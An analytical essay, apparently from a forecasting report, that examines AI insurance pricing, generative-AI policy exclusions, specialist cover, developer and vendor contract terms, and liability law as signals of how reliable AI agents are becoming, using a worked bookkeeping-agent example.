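Suppose the bookkeeping firm wants $5 million of cover for its agent, and any claim would use up the whole limit. If the yearly chance of a claim is 0.2%, the expected loss is

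0.002 × $5,000,000 = $10,000

But the insurer may have so little data that any chance from 0.1% to 2% seems plausible. If it prices at the top of that range, it charges $100,000. If later data showed that the chance had been 0.2% all along, this part of the price would fall tenfold, even though the agent hadn't changed.

Premiums also depend on accumulation, the risk that one defect in a shared model causes many claims at once. With 1,000 such clients whose failures are independent, the insurer expects two claims a year, and $30 million is enough to pay them in 99.5% of years. If one defect could hit 100 clients at once, the insurer needs $500 million. Holding the extra $470 million, at an assumed cost of 5% a year, adds $23,500 per client. The table assumes that costs and profit take 30% of the premium.

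| | Little data | Good data |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Uncertainty loading | $90,000 | $0 |
| Accumulation loading | $23,500 | $23,500 |
| Costs and profit | $52,900 | $14,400 |
| Premium | $176,400 | $47,900 |

Better data cuts the whole premium by a factor of only 3.7, because the insurer still has to charge for shared failures. Conversely, if the agent becomes ten times as reliable but the insurer has no way of knowing, the premium stays at $176,400.

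Collecting the data from claims alone would be slow. By the rule of three, an insurer would need 1,500 client-years without a claim to show that the yearly chance of one is below 0.2%, and the clients would probably have replaced their agents several times by then.

### Exclusions since January 2026

Until recently, most business policies were silent about AI, neither naming nor excluding it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was under this silent cover as of March 2026, so insurers were carrying risk they had not priced.

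Insurers can now remove some of that risk with three standard exclusions for general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording and is a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, made them available in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each.

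| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the source |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses, so they treat a chatbot and an agent alike. They matter less for office agents than the headlines suggest. If the bookkeeping agent sends $100,000 to the wrong account, nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so the firm would probably turn to its professional liability or crime insurance anyway.

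Broader exclusions do apply to that kind of loss. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability, directors' and officers' liability, and fiduciary liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation that AI was involved would be enough to trigger it.

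Other lines of insurance vary in how they treat AI risks. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for these risks. Some insurers are narrowing errors-and-omissions policies for technology companies, while others are adding AI cover to them. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis that found a shift in professional liability policies more generally during 2025, from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely.

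Finding out which insurers have filed AI exclusions is much easier than finding out which ones use them. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, and its list of active filers includes Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability across 49 states by mid-2026. That is about 48 per state, so most of the total may come from a few dozen insurers filing the same forms in every state.

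An insurer may file a form just to have the option. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. The Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. But the broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies.

Regulators have rarely objected. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, includes filing data showing an approval rate of just over 41% for early 2026, but a refusal rate below 1%. If the remaining filings were still pending, regulators had approved over 97% of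 those they had decided, which is compatible with The Information's figure.

About 40% of the generative-AI exclusions in those data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only once a loss has used up the limit of another policy. This suggests that insurers worry more about very large losses than about frequent small ones. That worry could reflect a persistent tail, but it could also reflect a lack of data, because insurers have the fewest past claims for the largest losses.

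ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI. These would be more useful to a forecaster than the January forms, because insurers could then exclude agents while still covering chatbots, or the reverse.

### What insurers will cover

Affirmative cover is insurance that names AI errors as a covered loss. Munich Re has sold it since 2018 under the name aiSure. The insurer and client agree on an accuracy level or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system performs worse than that.

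Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover for underperformance, invented output and other inaccuracies. Before insuring a client, it tests their models and checks their risk management. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla declines to insure mental health applications or anything related to medical diagnostics.

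The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose founders include a former chief operating officer of METR (Fortune, 2025), offers up to $50 million in coverage and certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard calls for safeguards such as filters that check an agent's answers against source material, and agents must pass outside tests every quarter. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a client's use of generative AI.

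Some large insurers have added AI wording to ordinary policies instead. CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL had earlier added coverage to its cyber policies for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The bookkeeping firm presumably rents its agent's model from a large provider, so it would not qualify for that coverage.

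PYMNTS reports that standalone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. If the cheapest policies have the lowest limits and the most expensive have the highest, clients pay roughly 0.02% to 0.8% of the limit each year. The cautious insurer in the example charges 3.5%, so the insurers that sell cover don't seem to be pricing at the top of a very wide range.

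Insurers that offer low premiums or high limits may be covering less, so those terms are hard to interpret without the policy wording. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies apply only to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the client can't explain. Read strictly, that exclusion could rule out most agents.

### Missing data, or high losses?

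*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which the research organisation GovAI lists among its publications, contends that "insurability is trending the wrong way". It argues that agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability, so people give them more consequential work and the worst losses get larger. When rare, large losses dominate, an insurer needs more capital for the same expected loss, and premiums can become unaffordable. The paper's lead author works for AIUC, which would gain from more demand for specialist cover.

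The same report also has evidence that points the other way. Each year from 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents doubled while its index of AI use grew 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The average incident would have to cost five times as much to offset that fall. According to the report, these data are noisy and combine many kinds of harm.

Its evidence for rising severity is mostly a series of cases, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. But the worst case on record tends to get worse as incidents accumulate, even if the typical incident doesn't change. The claim that reliability lags behind capability also shares a weakness with Rabanser and colleagues' reliability scores, which can stay flat while failures fall quickly. The argument gives insurers good reason to expect larger losses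 as agents take on more work, but it is weaker evidence that rare failures are declining slowly.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on the fact that insurers can't see which models their clients run, what the models do, or whether the promised controls exist. It relies on an October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which judged generative AI against nine conditions for insurability and found that it failed three. CSIS consistently names maximum possible loss and unequal information as two of the three, but it gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. The difference matters here because a high failure rate would show up in loss frequency.

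CSIS illustrates how unpredictable severity is with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars in the Air Canada case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, including $25 million that criminals stole from the engineering firm Arup using deepfakes. Only the Air Canada loss came from an AI system making a mistake in its work, so the range is very weak evidence of how much losses from agent errors vary.

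The lawsuits that seem to worry insurers are also a poor measure of agent reliability. Cases involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal says that most AI litigation has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. An agent could infringe a copyright, for example, without making a mistake.

The simplest explanation is that insurers lack data. The Lloyd's Market Association said that responses to its 2025 survey mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that claims are still sparse and quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re saying that insurers who can't test a model "end up pricing uncertainty rather than risk".

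Insurers' behaviour supports this reading. Munich Re and Armilla sell cover for systems they have examined, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance says that model errors can't be fully avoided. If insurers mainly feared high loss rates, testing a system should make them less willing to cover it.

Surveys of losses don't establish that losses are common either. Rosanes cites a 2026 Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. Losses could still be rare, because someone with 100 clients, each with a 0.2% yearly chance of a loss, has an 18% chance of seeing at least one in a year. Calculating a rate would require the number of clients and the number of losses.

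Besides lacking data, insurers face the risk that one AI error could trigger many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Three providers account for over 80% of the business market for foundation models. Even a very reliable model could cause such losses if its rare failures hit many clients at once, so insurers might keep excluding shared failures long after agents become dependable.

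The exclusions therefore barely help decide between the forecasts. The current wave of exclusions might have had a probability of 0.75 if reliability gaps are closing smoothly and 0.8 if a long tail persists, which would lower the probability of smooth closure from 50% to about 48%.

### How cyber insurance developed

Cyber insurance is the usual precedent. Insurers sold narrow policies with low limits in the late 1990s, then removed digital losses from general liability insurance over the next two decades while a specialist market grew. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them a record of losses to use in setting prices. CSIS estimates the whole process took about 20 years.

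Attacks did not become rare in that time, but the market grew because insurers learned what losses cost and could charge for them. AI cover could grow in the same way even if a long tail of failures persisted, as long as insurers could estimate how often those rare failures happened.

Cyber insurance prices also moved for reasons other than the security of the average client. In a study cited by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security. A surge in ransomware then pushed premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021. A forecaster who relied on prices alone would have missed the growing risk before the surge.

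*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that businesses with cyber insurance still recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. A mature market in agent insurance would therefore be weak evidence that a firm could safely stop supervising its agents.

AI insurers will be less able than cyber insurers to rely on external scans of a client's systems. Such a scan can find open ports or malware, but Insurance Thought Leadership notes that it can't show what an agent has authority to do or which payments need approval.

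*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers test each client's agent instead of relying on a long claims record. This seems sensible, and it would make prices respond much sooner when agents improve. However, Gallagher Re considers current evaluations unfit for underwriting, and Insurance Thought Leadership has seen no public demonstration that a test score predicts how often losses occur or how large they are. Prices based on benchmark scores would also add little to what the benchmarks already show.

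### What each forecast predicts

The most useful insurance terms would change before claims arrive and depend more on the AI agent than on the insurer's general caution.

| Term | Smooth closure | Persistent tail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-review conditions | Insurers drop them, even for large payments | They remain for costly, irreversible actions | Leads |
| Price per task for the same cover | Keeps falling along with failures | Falls as data improve, then levels off | Leads if insurers price from tests, otherwise lags |
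| Exclusions | Insurers make exceptions for tested agents, then cover most agents | They remain even for tested agents | Moves early, but mostly reflects missing data |
| Deductibles | Clients bear less of each large loss | Clients keep bearing much of each large loss | Lags |
| Limits | Rise far above $50 million without extra review | Stay low, or rise only where people approve actions | Lags |
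| Claims per million tasks | Small and large claims fall together | Large claims fall much more slowly | Lags by years |

Human-review conditions are the best indicator among these terms. An underwriter can ask whether an agent recommends payments or makes them, and can require a person to approve payments above a certain size. The insurer can revise that requirement at the next yearly renewal, long before receiving many claims.

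The difference in price between reviewed and unreviewed work would be an even better indicator. Suppose an insurer quotes two prices for the agent that pays invoices, one with a person checking every payment and one without. The agent's expected loss is $10.50 per task, $10 of it from large losses, so if the checks catch everything, the discount for them should be about $10.50. After a tenfold fall in ordinary mistakes, the discount would drop to $1.05 if large losses fell just as fast, but only to $10.05 if they didn't fall at all. Accumulation would affect this difference less than it affects the full premium if both quotes include a similar extra charge for it. The insurer would also have to check that the reviewers were still catching errors.

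*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly argues for placing human oversight where it reduces expected claims and the largest losses, instead of keeping it everywhere to protect against liability.

Price per task is easy to misread because many insurers don't measure how much their clients use agents. Insurance Thought Leadership says insurers usually price technology liability policies from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. If a client's use grew 4.5-fold in a year while its premium stayed the same, the price per task would fall by 78%, even if the insurer hadn't reassessed the agents' reliability. For price per task to be a useful sign of reliability, insurers would need to base premiums on tool calls or some other record of exposure, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends.

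Charging every client the same price also causes a selection effect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* calculates that clients with low-risk agents, such as those that process documents, would subsidise agents in financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and then leave the pool. Average claims among the remaining clients would rise even if no agent had become worse.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays, is a weak indicator of the tail unless it is large. With a $1,000 deductible, the client pays the full cost of a $50 bookkeeping error but only 1% of a $100,000 loss. A forecaster studying the tail would need to know how much of a six-figure loss the client pays.

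Claims are the most direct evidence, but they are also the slowest to arrive. A mistake made in 2027 might not be discovered until a year later, and a dispute over it could easily last beyond the end of 2030. Small claims will arrive first, so an early fall in claims would be compatible with reliability gaps either closing smoothly or persisting in a long tail.

A much stronger signal would be an established insurer offering at least $5 million of cover for an agent that makes irreversible payments, at nearly the same price with or without human review. A policy that capped each payment at a few hundred dollars would not count. Suppose the chance of such an offer by the end of 2028 is 30% if reliability gaps are closing smoothly and 10% if a long tail persists. Seeing one by then would raise the probability of smooth closure from 50% to 75%, while not seeing one would lower it only to about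 44%.

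## Contract terms and liability law

Like an insurer, a seller that agrees to pay for its agent's mistakes has money at stake, but it usually has better data than an insurer. A company that sells the invoice agent to a thousand firms has the 30,000 tasks needed to test for rare large losses once each firm has run 30. If it then offers to cover large losses, it probably expects few of them.

Model developers have less of this data than sellers of finished agents, because they often can't see how the work turned out. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement also lets it use business customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, so it can make little use of that content to measure error rates.

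### What a warranty reveals

Suppose a seller promises to pay an amount r whenever its invoice agent makes a large mistake, and buyers will pay an extra m per task for that promise. If a large mistake has probability f, the promise costs the seller f × r per task, so it makes money only if

f < m / r

With r at $100,000 and m at $5 (the price of the review the firm could then drop), f has to be below one in 20,000. The agent that sends money to the wrong account once in 10,000 tasks would cost its seller $10 a task, while one that did so once in 100,000 tasks would cost $1 and leave a profit of $4. Buyers could therefore tell the two agents apart from the offer alone.

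Weaker promises reveal much less:

| What the seller offers for an extra $5 a task | Implied rate of large mistakes |
|---|---|
| Pays the full $100,000 | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| Pays in full, and treats another $5 a task as advertising | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Pays in full, but only a tenth of large mistakes qualify | Below 1 in 2,000 |
| Pays at most $1,000 per mistake | Below 1 in 200 |

A seller with a very reliable agent may still refuse to offer a warranty. Customers may check the agent's work less, or give it more access than it needs, if the seller pays for the damage. One defect could also harm every customer in the same week, an accumulation risk that insurers charge for. Sellers of ordinary software have long capped their liability, however well the software works. A missing warranty is therefore much weaker evidence of unreliability than a generous warranty is of reliability.

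### What model developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer output "as is" and disclaim any warranty that the services or outputs are accurate. They limit Anthropic's liability, even for negligence, to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and exclude liability for lost profits and lost data. A customer whose agent deleted a database might receive no compensation for the lost data.

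OpenAI's 2025 agreement is slightly more generous. It warrants that the service will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", and its liability cap has an exception for gross negligence. But it doesn't promise accurate output either, and the cap is again 12 months of payments. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from an automated tracker, still shows that cap in the version dated 1 January 2026.

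If the bookkeeping firm pays $24,000 a year for its model, then under either cap it could recover at most 24% of a $100,000 payment to the wrong account. The firm would first have to show that the developer was liable, which is hard when the contract disclaims accuracy.

Both developers do offer indemnities, which are promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the customer. The indemnities apply to intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the agent's output copied someone's work, but not to a supplier's claim that the agent paid the wrong account. The cap doesn't apply to the intellectual property claims. One explanation for the difference in coverage is that the developer chose the training data and knows what is in it, whereas a wrong payment also depends on the customer's instructions and permissions. OpenAI's agreement also includes an indemnity from the customer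 to OpenAI. If a software company builds a bookkeeping product on OpenAI's model and a client sues both, the software company may have to cover OpenAI's costs.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are more explicit about agents: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions, and must raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider.

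Anthropic's standard terms don't promise uninterrupted service either, though uptime is much easier to promise than accuracy because both sides can check whether a server responded, while someone has to judge whether each result is accurate. Cloud contracts often guarantee 99.9% uptime, but an agent could meet that guarantee and still pay the wrong supplier every time.

### Payment per resolved case

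Sellers of finished customer-service agents take on more risk. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a model in which customers pay only when the agent achieves an agreed outcome, such as a resolved conversation or a saved cancellation. Intercom charges similarly for its agent, Fin. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says "we now carry a lot of the risk" because weaker performance means less revenue.

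But the seller's revenue depends mostly on average performance. Suppose it charges $1 per resolved conversation. Raising the resolution rate from 65% to 80% increases its revenue from $65 to $80 per 100 conversations. Suppose also that in 1% of the resolved conversations, the agent promised a refund that the company using it doesn't offer. The customers probably left happy, so these count as resolved. Cutting such errors to 0.1% would earn the seller nothing extra, or 72 cents per 100 conversations if it had been refunding its fee for each error.

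The trade publication Salesforce Ben raises the related problem of who decides whether a case was resolved. A conversation may end without the customer getting what they needed, or the agent may do 90% of the work before passing it to a person. Sierra defines outcomes with each customer in a private offer, according to its AWS Marketplace listing, so outsiders can't tell whether the definitions have become stricter or looser over time.

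Intercom also sells Fin with two guarantees. One, the *Fin Guarantee*, refunds dissatisfied new customers what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million, if they ask within 90 days and have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. It doesn't cover losses caused by wrong answers. A sample of 250 conversations also reveals little about rare errors, since a customer could see no serious errors in that many even if Fin's serious-error rate were 1.2%.

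Fin's site also advertises a larger guarantee, which pays each customer in a programme for high-volume users $1 million if they don't reach a 65% resolution rate. If 99% of those customers reach it, the guarantee costs an average of $10,000 per customer, which a marketing budget could easily cover. The agent could also leave 35% of conversations unresolved without triggering a payment. Outside these promotions, Fin's AWS Marketplace listing makes fees non-refundable unless the law requires a refund.

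| Seller | Performance promise | Most the seller pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None on accuracy | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI | Service matches its documentation | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
| Intercom, refund | Satisfaction in the first 90 days | Fees for Fin, up to $1 million |
| Intercom, high-volume programme | 65% resolution rate | $1 million |
| Sierra | Agreed outcomes | No charge when the agent misses the outcome; other terms are private |

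None of these public promises covers the full cost of one expensive wrong action. A rise in Fin's guaranteed resolution rate from 65% to 85% would show that average performance had improved, which is consistent with both forecasts.

### Rules that allocate losses

Courts and legislatures also decide who pays for an agent's mistakes, but their rules mostly apply regardless of the error rate. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for information on its website, as Rosanes notes, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

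The case against Air Canada arose from one wrong answer, so a chatbot that made one mistake in a million answers could have led to the same dispute. Error rates still had some relevance, because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with a strong testing record might do better. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned the company using the chatbot, not the one that built it.

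The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A bill introduced in the Vermont General Assembly, *H.855* (2026), would bar the same defence.

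The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A contract can't exclude the liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

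The directive would do little to help the bookkeeping firm. It entitles individuals to compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for damage to property used only for business or loss of data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong account.

### Separating the law from reliability

A new rule can change contracts without any change in how reliable agents are. If a legislature made sellers pay for the invoice agent's large mistakes, sellers would probably raise the price by about $10 a task and drop their liability caps, which would no longer protect them. Someone who looked only at the contracts might conclude that errors had become rare because sellers were accepting responsibility for them. California's rule may have a milder effect. In Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, lawyers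 advise companies to state clearly in their contracts who is responsible for what.

To correct for this, a forecaster can compare one seller's terms for similar services, in one jurisdiction, at different dates. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) applied California law, as the current terms do for American customers. Between the two versions, models improved greatly and California's new rule took effect, but the accuracy disclaimer and the clause on human review kept the same wording, and the liability cap stayed at 12 months' fees.

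The terms for European customers are a second comparison, because Anthropic now puts them under Irish law in the same document. If only the European terms change after December 2026, the directive is the likely cause. If Anthropic accepts liability for wrong actions both in Europe and elsewhere, better agents are a more plausible explanation, although competition could have the same effect.

OpenAI's terms show that a single clause can be misleading, even within one company. The *Business Terms* from November 2023 made customers responsible for checking output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The 2025 agreement kept the responsibility but dropped those words. The change does not clearly show growing confidence in the models, because OpenAI's consumer terms of January 2026 still call for human review, and its November 2026 terms for agents require users to oversee them.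 New disclaimers can also result from new products rather than less accurate models. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* records, for example, that OpenAI added disclaimers for its financial services in September 2026.

Because these terms change so little, today's caps and disclaimers are weak evidence. For example, if the chance of seeing them is 85% when reliability gaps are closing smoothly and 90% when a long tail persists, then seeing them lowers the probability of smooth closure from 50% to about 49%.

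### Caps, warranties and disputes under each forecast

| Term | Smooth closure | Persistent tail |
|---|---|---|
| Liability caps | Rise well above yearly fees, even for irreversible actions | Stay near yearly fees, or rise only for work that people review |
| Accuracy warranties | Cover wrong actions and pay for the loss | Cover average success and refund fees |
| Human-review clauses | Shrink to a short list of tasks, then disappear | Remain, with more detail about payments and deletions |
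| Disputes between developer and deployer | Large and small disputes both become rarer per million tasks | Small disputes become rarer, but large ones keep arriving |

Liability caps and accuracy warranties are the best of these indicators, because a seller that raises them puts its own money at risk. A human-review clause costs the seller nothing to keep, so it may stay in contracts for many years after review is no longer needed. The clause also doesn't show whether customers review anything.

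Suppose by the end of 2028 a large developer or agent seller promises in its standard terms to pay for wrong actions, up to ten times a customer's yearly fees, without requiring human review. For the bookkeeping firm, that limit would be $240,000, enough to cover the misdirected payment. If the chance of such a promise is 20% under smooth closure and 5% under a persistent tail, seeing one would raise the probability of smooth closure from 50% to 80%. Not seeing one would lower it only to about 46%. The forecaster would still have to check that no new law had required the promise.

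Disputes could reveal more about the causes of agent failures than contract terms do. Rosanes describes the likely argument, in which the business using the agent blames the developer, and the developer replies that the business misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. Such a dispute could have followed when Replit's agent deleted a database.

Few of these arguments will be public, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration. Forecasters will mostly see cases brought by outsiders, such as suppliers, who never signed the contract and so aren't bound by its arbitration clause. In California, a developer and a deployer facing such a claim can't defend themselves by saying the agent acted autonomously, but they can blame each other. The evidence they present could show in detail why the agent failed.
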